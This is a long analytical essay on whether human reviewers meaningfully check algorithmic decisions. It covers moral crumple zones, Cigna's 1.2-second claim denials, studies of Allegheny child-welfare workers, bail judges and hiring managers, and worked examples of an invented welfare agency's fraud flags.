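The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the second half of Green's argument its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This differs from the responsibility gap that philosophers describe, in which there is nobody to blame, because here the blame falls on the wrong person.

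One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators, who had relied on the panel.

Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to use a poorly tested system that was known to do badly on Black faces.

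The idea of a crumple zone fits the Detroit officers less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the officers could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone and had good reason to. Green accepts that operators should bear some responsibility, depending on whether they could reasonably be expected to do the job. A welfare officer with twenty minutes per file and access to bank statements would be more to blame for a mistake than one who sees only a score.

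### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops* (2019), the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, the sociologist Karen Levy and the philosopher Daniel Susser distinguish two questions that people often confuse: whether a human is involved in a decision, and whether one appears to be. A system may seem automated while hidden workers do part of the job, or seem human while a computer decides. They call the second case "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate older objects, such as a phone camera's shutter sound.

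The appearance of human review affects how people respond to decisions. A claimant who gets a letter signed by an officer will probably write back about her circumstances. If she knew that a computer had matched her address against a list, she would ask to see the list. Similarly, voters who wrongly believe that officials examine every case see no need for stricter rules on the software.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a different confusion, in which lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. The article lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the affected person's dignity, slowing the process down and accepting legal responsibility. These roles need different people and different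 working conditions. For example, an officer whose role is to listen needs time with the claimant, while one who corrects errors needs records from another source. The scholars recommend that lawmakers choose the role and then regulate the person and the machine together.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is itself misleading. It fits a remotely operated robot, which sends sensor information to a person and receives instructions back. A decision about a benefit has no such loop, because records go in and a letter goes out to somebody else. *Humanwashing* compares the phrase to "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. When an organisation advertises a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues want people to ask what effect that person has on decisions and what evidence shows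 it. Where no effect is evident, they suspect humanwashing. Their test is sensible, but outsiders can rarely apply it because few organisations publish how often their reviewers change decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-documented case of sign-off in name only comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, writing that the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the letter.

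*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that, according to internal records, one Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months in 2022. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

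Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to the patients who later sued, it picks out treatments that do not meet preset criteria, and doctors then reject them in batches of hundreds or thousands. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, but at twenty minutes each they would take 100,000 hours, or two months' work for about 300 full-time doctors.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could mean that a doctor glanced at each one, or that she spent ten minutes on a batch of 500. Ten minutes might be long enough to check that a rule makes medical sense, but not to see whether it suits any of the 500 patients. A simple rule about which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test may not need a doctor to apply it. But then Cigna could have told van Terheyden that his claim had failed a rule, and he would have known what to dispute. Instead, the doctor's signature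 suggested that someone had considered his case.

Cigna has called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits are "based on a fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The company also says that only a small subset of services goes through the process (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it uses the process to help pay for common, cheap tests and treatments and to decide whether certain services are medically necessary.

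Cigna uses PxDx for only a small share of services, but that doesn't help the patients whose claims did go through it. For them, whether a doctor made the decision matters much more than whether PxDx is called an "algorithm".

Patients who sued in federal court in California in July 2023 say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. They also rely on a California rule that only a competent licensed physician may refuse care on medical grounds.

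The judge narrowed the case in March 2025. A Cigna medical officer stated that anyone whose claim is denied through PxDx receives a particular letter, and that three of the six patients suing had no such letter. Those three offered no evidence to the contrary and so could not challenge the use of PxDx, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge also dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, according to Cigna's answer, but let the other three pursue their claims about the process. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, Courthouse News explains.

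By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and no court has yet decided whether the process was unlawful.

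Reviewers can lose their influence for reasons other than speed. UnitedHealth, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over a tool that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. Documents from the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. Such employees may be unable to act on what they read, even if they read every file.

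### Green's alternative

Green doesn't want to leave algorithms to run by themselves. He proposes a two-stage process, which he calls institutional oversight, that would require agency leaders to justify a system before they use it.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are off limits however accurate the system is, and Green counts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous, transparent tests have shown it to be accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

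| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a claimant was overpaid needs little discretion. Under Green's scheme, the invented agency's officers should therefore decide, and they should use the original system's flags only if tests show the flags help. The excellent system, with its 20 mistakes, could decide alone. People who think claimants are owed a human decision would reject letting it do so, even if they agree with Green about everything else.

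Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves that it does. If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that the combination improves decisions. He suggests testing the combination first on members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will use the algorithm. After launch, the agency must keep monitoring how they use it.

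In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the process US regulators use to make rules, in which they publish a draft and answer the public's comments.

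### Can institutions do better than reviewers?

One objection is that institutions rubber-stamp too. A councillor who approves a 200-page report without reading it behaves much like the officer who clicks "approve". She also relies on the agency that wants the system to write the report.

There are still two reasons to prefer her vote. It is one decision about the whole system, so it is realistic to spend several weeks on it, which nobody can do for each of 5,850 files. It is also public, so opponents can read the report and challenge it before anyone has lost a payment. However, proof before deployment can go out of date. HMRC ran a pilot of its child benefit checks with experienced staff and payroll records, then dropped both for the rollout. A council that had approved the pilot would have approved something different from what claimants experienced. Approval should therefore lapse when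 the agency changes the data, the staff or the scale.

Bans are harder to turn into a formality than human review, because a city that has banned police facial recognition has no matches for an officer to approve. But legislators have to agree on them. Before the EU proposed its AI Act, 62 civil society groups asked for red lines around uses such as predictive policing and risk scores in criminal justice. The proposal banned social scoring by public authorities but allowed most of the other uses as "high-risk". A ban also leaves the decision with people, so its value depends on how well they decide without the tool. Bans are therefore most attractive where accuracy is not the main worry, as with facial recognition, which would let the police follow everybody even if it made no errors.

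Audits could have exposed the Cigna figures early, since the company's records already contained them. An auditor hired by the company may hesitate to report problems if she wants to be hired again, so a regulator should choose her. She also needs a test that reviewers can't pass by keeping files open longer, such as adding files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 70 of 100, the organization can no longer present their review as a safeguard.

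A right to contest decisions helps only if people use it. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that in 2023 private insurers running Medicare plans, mostly for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed only about 12 percent of the refusals, but more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. That means at least 307,000 appeals succeeded and about 2.8 million refusals went uncontested. If only a quarter of the uncontested refusals were wrong, another 704,000 requests should have been approved. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the figures include refusals in which software played no part.

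A usable right to contest would therefore require little of the patient. For example, she could appeal with one phone call, or her treatment could continue until someone had answered the appeal. A person must still hear the appeal, so a right to contest moves human review to a later stage rather than replacing it. The success rate of appeals suggests that reviewers can do more than rubber-stamp decisions once patients have sent in new evidence, though insurers may also give way to avoid the cost of a dispute.

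Liability is the most direct answer to moral crumple zones. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that reviewers take on responsibility without gaining any power, and that the executives who design the process should answer for it. But hardly anyone will sue over a $350 blood test, so the Cigna plaintiffs say that only a class action is realistic. Victims may also be unable to prove that software handled their case, which insurers have sometimes denied, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

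The law could require the organisation, which has the records, to prove that human intervention is meaningful. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, find a basis for this in the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. They propose that organisations use the impact assessments the GDPR already requires for risky processing to show, before launch and throughout the system's life, that human intervention is meaningful. An organisation could fill in the assessment mechanically, but it would still have made a claim that a court can check. Liability will achieve little if courts accept the reviewer's signature as a defence, since companies would then have another reason to collect signatures.

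### What is lost without the reviewer

Clyde goes further than Green and doubts that individual review can work at all. Clyde argues that software makes so many decisions that an organisation with enough staff to review them all properly could have those staff make the decisions instead. This is true when reviewers must check every case, but a system that narrows down the cases can save a great deal of work and still leave time to review each flagged one. The invented agency's reviewers need 1,950 hours for the flagged files, while checking all 100,000 claimants at the same speed would take more than 33,000.

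Removing reviewers is also dangerous if nothing has replaced them. Green's safeguards need laws, budgets and votes, which may take years, while an agency can abolish its review team quickly. An agency that treated all human review as a sham would also lose checks that work, such as the payroll check in HMRC's pilot. It is more sensible to test the reviewers first and, if they fail, to give them better information or stop using the system. The software should act alone only if it has passed its own tests.

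Reviewers who don't stop any decisions may still know that something is wrong. Rucker and colleagues drew on documents and interviews with former Cigna officials, and the doctor who described clicking and submitting had done the job. If Cigna had fully automated the denials, fewer people could have told a journalist about them.

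## Whether reviewers catch wrong and discriminatory decisions

Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, so they are a poor guide to what reviewers can do when they have the time and power to disagree. Researchers have studied reviewers who had both in child protection, criminal courts, recruitment and lending. Some spotted errors caused by a computer fault. Others overrode good advice so badly that choosing at random would have worked better.

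The number of overrides does not show whether reviewers catch errors. External auditors found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases, the EDPS reports. The officers may have agreed without thinking or, if the tool was wrong in 5 percent of cases, may have corrected every mistake. Reviewers help only if they override wrong outputs more often than right ones, and researchers can measure that only when they know which outputs were wrong.

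### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given the workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from official records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation. A worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the tool.

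For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, which distorted the scores because the tool could miss a family's history with the agency. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 reports in which the worker was free to choose.

The workers used the tool. They investigated 58 percent of the highest-risk cases before it arrived and 71 percent afterwards, although they investigated about 45 percent of all reports in both periods. But they did not rely on it alone. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score the fault had lowered and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because after the visits the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families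 with wrongly lowered scores, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

They were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those marked by mistake. A family with a wrong mark was still more likely to be investigated than the average family. This result is more relevant to a welfare agency, whose system mostly errs by flagging blameless people. Judges in Maryland had the opposite tendency, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When officials had miscalculated a recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but accept ones that were too low for violent offences.

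Green distrusted Allegheny County's claim that its workers' discretion protected families, but this study gives the claim some support. However, the study's "correct" score is only what the model would have shown without the fault, and most of the distortions were small. The workers had also done the job for years without a score, and could open the original records, where the family's history was still right. New staff who have always had a score may not check those records.

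### Bail judges and hiring managers who overrule the system

Experienced judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw risk scores for missing a court date and for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

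A judge may override a recommendation because she is more lenient than the algorithm's designers, even if she judges risk accurately. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 800 it rated safest. As in the New York bail study, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

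On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same shares.

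The best judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also made different use of facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant was charged with a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

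This is strong evidence against the average judge, because bail law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not justify a bad prediction as mercy. The exact numbers depend on the estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, but several estimation methods gave similar results.

Managers who overrule hiring tests also seem to make worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Half the workers in these jobs leave within 99 days, and those hired with the test's help stayed about 25 percent longer.

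The firms' 445 managers then hired 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour rating. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. In the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions did not go with higher output, which counts against the explanation that managers were choosing productive workers over loyal ones.

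Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined an offer appears in their data to have overruled the test. They also did not assign discretion at random. They used several checks to limit these problems and concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they have information it lacks. Some of these decisions to overrule the test may still have been good.

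### Whether reviewers notice discrimination

A reviewer could correct many individual mistakes and still leave a discriminatory pattern in place. The largest experiment on this question suggests that even a warning may not prevent this.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to return, which allowed the researchers to pay the professionals more for choosing well.

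One third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both, and so favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also shifted their choices towards Germans, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

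They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. A model can therefore pass on its bias to people who often ignore its advice. In later interviews with 13 participants, the researchers found that people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model.

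The experiment had small stakes, with average earnings of around €5. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the model also used, and had no interview or reference that could show the model was wrong about someone. They could have corrected for the model's bias only by deliberately favouring the applicants it marked down.

American participants reacted similarly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, with the help of a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates with no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased,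 their choices shifted towards the candidates the model favoured, whether white or non-white.

In this experiment, people checking a biased system did worse than people working without one. But the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. A recruiter who sees an obviously stronger candidate at the bottom of a list has more reason to object.

Reviewers may also trust a system only when it confirms what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence". A welfare officer might immediately suspend the benefits of a flagged claimant with a foreign name, but phone one with a Dutch name to ask for an explanation. Suspensions would then be unequal even if the system flagged both groups fairly.

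Gaudeul and colleagues cite this work but found only limited support for it in their own data. People who preferred men agreed more often with the model that favored men, but they would often have made the same choice without it. The advice shifted everyone's decisions in its direction, while people's own preferences affected those decisions about as much as they did without advice.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) could predict when judges would depart from a sentencing algorithm's advice from defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants received longer sentences, which the review takes as a sign of possible bias. The departures did not look like a neutral correction of errors, but the correlation does not prove bias, because judges may know facts about a case that the researchers' data leave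 out.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. However, some judges followed the recommendations more than others, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The gap could grow this way even if no judge treated Black defendants worse than before. An earlier paper by Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

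Allegheny County had a better result. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the county introduced its tool, investigations of Black children fell slightly and those of white children rose slightly. Workers were about as willing to follow a high-risk rating for both groups, and neighbourhood poverty made no clear difference. Workers did not seem to add a disparity, but the changes were too small to show that they corrected an existing one.

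Reviewers can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more unequal. In the earlier example, the invented welfare agency wrongly flags 1,980 claimants with a migrant background and 2,970 others. If reviewers look a little less carefully at the first group and so correct a smaller share of its errors, that group will make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

| | Migrant background | Others |
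|---|---|---|
| Blameless claimants | 19,800 | 79,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,980 (10%) | 2,970 (3.75%) |
| Share of wrong flags that reviewers clear | 40% | 60% |
| Still wrongly flagged | 1,188 (6%) | 1,188 (1.5%) |

The reviewers spare more than half of the people who were wrongly flagged, and both groups are better off. But blameless claimants with a migrant background were 2.7 times as likely as others to be flagged before the review, and are four times as likely afterwards. A manager who counted only the corrected mistakes would miss this increase in the relative gap.

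### Why the results differ

The Allegheny workers could detect a computing error by checking a correct record, whereas the bail judges had to predict what defendants would do, and no file contains that answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks with a truth that people could in principle discover from predictions of behaviour. Deciding whether a claimant was overpaid is mostly the first kind of task, so the fraud check is more like Allegheny than bail.

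A reviewer still needs access to the true facts. The professionals in Gaudeul's study had only the information the models used, and did little to correct them. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not improve their decisions on average unless they also had information about the patient's circumstances. But extra information does not help everyone. Interviews did not help the hiring managers, and most bail judges misused the facts that the algorithm lacked. A payslip that settles whether someone worked in March is much more useful to a reviewer than an impression of her character.

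Explaining a system's output to reviewers does not reliably help them catch its errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose worse treatments. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that an explanation might have helped the Allegheny workers notice the fault, but might also have persuaded them not to open the original records.

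Reviewers need time to look for other evidence. Studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely more on a system. The bail judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. But no one has shown that more time helps a reviewer who has no other evidence to look at.

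Experience does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The best and worst bail judges also had similar levels of experience. Judges rarely learn whether a defendant they jailed would have behaved well, so years on the job may teach them little about their mistakes. The professionals in Gaudeul's interviews also complained about a lack of feedback.

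When a reviewer sees the score may also matter. If she sees it before reading the file, she may look for reasons to agree with it. The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own judgement before the system shows its output, as some radiologists do. This takes longer, but it lets an auditor check how often reviewers changed their judgement after seeing the score, and whether the changes were improvements.

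Reviewers also respond to how a decision could affect them. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help unemployed people received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Albright thinks that the Kentucky recommendations changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may find it easier to release someone if she can point to a recommendation when things go wrong.

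Making reviewers more accountable does not always make them more accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some experiments have found that accountability reduces automation bias. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges about to face an election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Voters notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but they never learn that someone kept in jail would have been harmless.

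Finally, people stop paying attention when errors are rare. Only 10 of every 1,000 flags from the excellent system in an earlier section are wrong. An officer who reads 20 flagged files a day would see one wrong flag a week, and after a month or two of agreeing with the system she may stop looking for one. Airport baggage screeners face the same problem, so airports insert images of fictional weapons at random and tell the screener at once whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends copying this method.

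*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, where review should matter most.

### Which conditions researchers have tested

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from an interdisciplinary paper by Sterz and colleagues (2024). A reviewer must have the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Faas and colleagues describe agency as self-control, which a tired reviewer may lack. The evidence for the four conditions is uneven, although all of them seem necessary.

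| Condition | In the fraud check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | The officer can stop a suspension | Reviewers had this power in all the main studies, including those in which they did badly, so it is not sufficient |
| Information | She can see payroll records or the claimant's reply | Allegheny's staff corrected scores when other records were right, but nobody assigned the information at random |
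| Agency | She has time, and no manager punishes overrides | Kentucky's recommendations and judicial elections show that incentives change decisions, though not that better incentives make them more accurate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to get the case right, even if the agency loses money | Mostly interviews, such as those by Gaudeul and colleagues |

The EDPS cites experiments in which people who saw a system fail during training later showed less automation bias. These experiments concerned industrial process control, where a failure is usually easier to spot than a wrong fraud flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same kind of training, using cases known to be wrong, and adds that overriding the system should not harm the careers of reviewers whose employers measure throughput.

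Research published in 2026 has mostly collected earlier findings instead of testing them again. *Man and machine*, a review, describes small effects in laboratory studies. In one study, participants changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. The review also reports a trial in which judges followed a bail tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time.

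A more favourable review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools and found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used them. This suggests that officials can do better with a tool than without one, but does not show that they catch the tool's mistakes.

### The fraud check with reviewers

Suppose the invented agency has officers review all 5,850 flags before it stops any payments. At two minutes a file, this takes 195 hours, or about five weeks for one officer, compared with 1,950 hours at twenty minutes a file.

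Assume that the reviewers are fairly good, and clear half of the wrong flags but only a tenth of the right ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 2,475 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Precision | 15% | 25% |

The review spares 2,475 people from losing their payments, but three out of four suspensions are still wrong, and another 90 overpaid claimants go undetected.

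Precision after review depends on how well reviewers separate right flags from wrong ones:

right flags ÷ wrong flags after review = (right flags ÷ wrong flags before review) × (share of right flags kept ÷ share of wrong flags kept)

Here the reviewers keep 90 percent of the right flags and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong flags rises by a factor of 1.8. If they cleared half of all flags at random, the ratio would not change and precision would stay at 15 percent, but the agency could still report that its staff had overturned 2,925 decisions.

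The Allegheny figures give a rough idea of what trained staff might achieve. Workers there investigated 71 percent of the cases that deserved a mandatory mark and 57 percent of those that wrongly had one. At those rates, the agency's reviewers would leave 639 correct flags and about 2,820 wrong ones in place, a precision of only 18 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who sometimes had good reasons not to investigate a high-risk family, such as a recent investigation. Still, it shows that reviewers can detect errors at a statistically clear rate and leave most of the harm in place.

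If reviewers keep 90 percent of the right flags, they must also clear about 84 percent of the wrong ones for most suspensions to be correct. That is hard for people who mainly see the same data the computer used. Asking the claimants first makes the task much easier. In the earlier example, 3,960 of the wrongly flagged claimants answered a letter with proof. That would leave officers 1,890 files, which take 630 hours at twenty minutes each, plus the time to read the letters.

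If the officers again cleared half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones, 495 wrong flags and 810 right ones would remain. Precision would be 62 percent, even though the officers' judgement hadn't improved. They might find the remaining cases harder, because they involve people who didn't reply. But even if the officers cleared no flags, 990 blameless people would lose their payments, fewer than half as many as when the officers reviewed every flag without hearing from the people flagged.

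### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Each kind of evidence so far has a limitation. The Allegheny fault was an accident that nobody can repeat, the bail and hiring researchers could only observe what people chose to do, and most experiments used invented cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks with indirect measures, or on theory. An agency could run a better experiment on the cases its own system flags.

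During the trial, every flagged claimant would keep her payment, so reviewers' mistakes could not hurt her. The agency would randomly assign each flag to a reviewer who sees only the score and the file, or to one who also sees payroll records and the claimant's reply. It would also randomly vary whether the reviewer has two or twenty minutes, and whether the reviewer records an opinion before or after seeing the score, for eight combinations in total.

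Separate investigators, who know neither the score nor the reviewer's decision, would then find out whether each claimant was overpaid. The agency should add some unflagged claimants to the same queue with an invented flag, to see whether reviewers treat the flag itself as proof. It should also check all the files with a simple program that compares payroll records with declarations, because reviewers who do no better than this program add nothing to it.

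If the trial included all 5,850 flags, each comparison (for instance, two minutes of review against twenty) would split the 4,950 wrong flags into two groups of 2,475. That is usually enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear, if the agency uses many reviewers. With only five, one unusually careful officer could distort the result. Reviewing would take about 1,070 hours. The investigations would cost far more, though the agency could save money by investigating a random sample.

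The trial should last for months. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. A short trial could have covered only the period when the judges followed the tool most closely. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for designing experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

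The agency would then compare how many right and wrong flags the reviewers cleared in each combination and for each group of claimants. If reviewers with only the score and the file cleared right and wrong flags at similar rates, even with twenty minutes, Green would be right that their review is a false comfort. If reviewers did much better with payroll records and a reply, the law should require that evidence as well as a reviewer. If they cleared fewer wrong flags for claimants with a migrant background, the agency would need auditors to watch the reviewers as well as the system. The agency would have to promise in advance to publish the results, because it would be tempted to withhold them if its reviewers were guessing.

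## Whether better systems remove the need for a human

A trial like that would test reviewers with only one version of the agency's system, and developers keep improving these systems. A reviewer who improves a poor system's decisions may make a good system's decisions worse, even if she is equally careful with both.

### When overrides reduce errors

Overriding a yes-or-no decision corrects a mistake if the machine was wrong and creates one if it was right. A reviewer's overrides therefore reduce errors only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. If she overrides 100 outputs of which 40 were wrong, she removes 40 mistakes and adds 60.

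Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, corrects half of the machine's wrong outputs and spoils 2 percent of its right ones.

| | Machine 80% accurate | Machine 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 10 |
| Corrected by the reviewer | 100 | 5 |
| Right outputs | 800 | 990 |
| Spoiled by the reviewer | 16 | about 20 |
| Net effect | 84 fewer mistakes | about 15 more mistakes |

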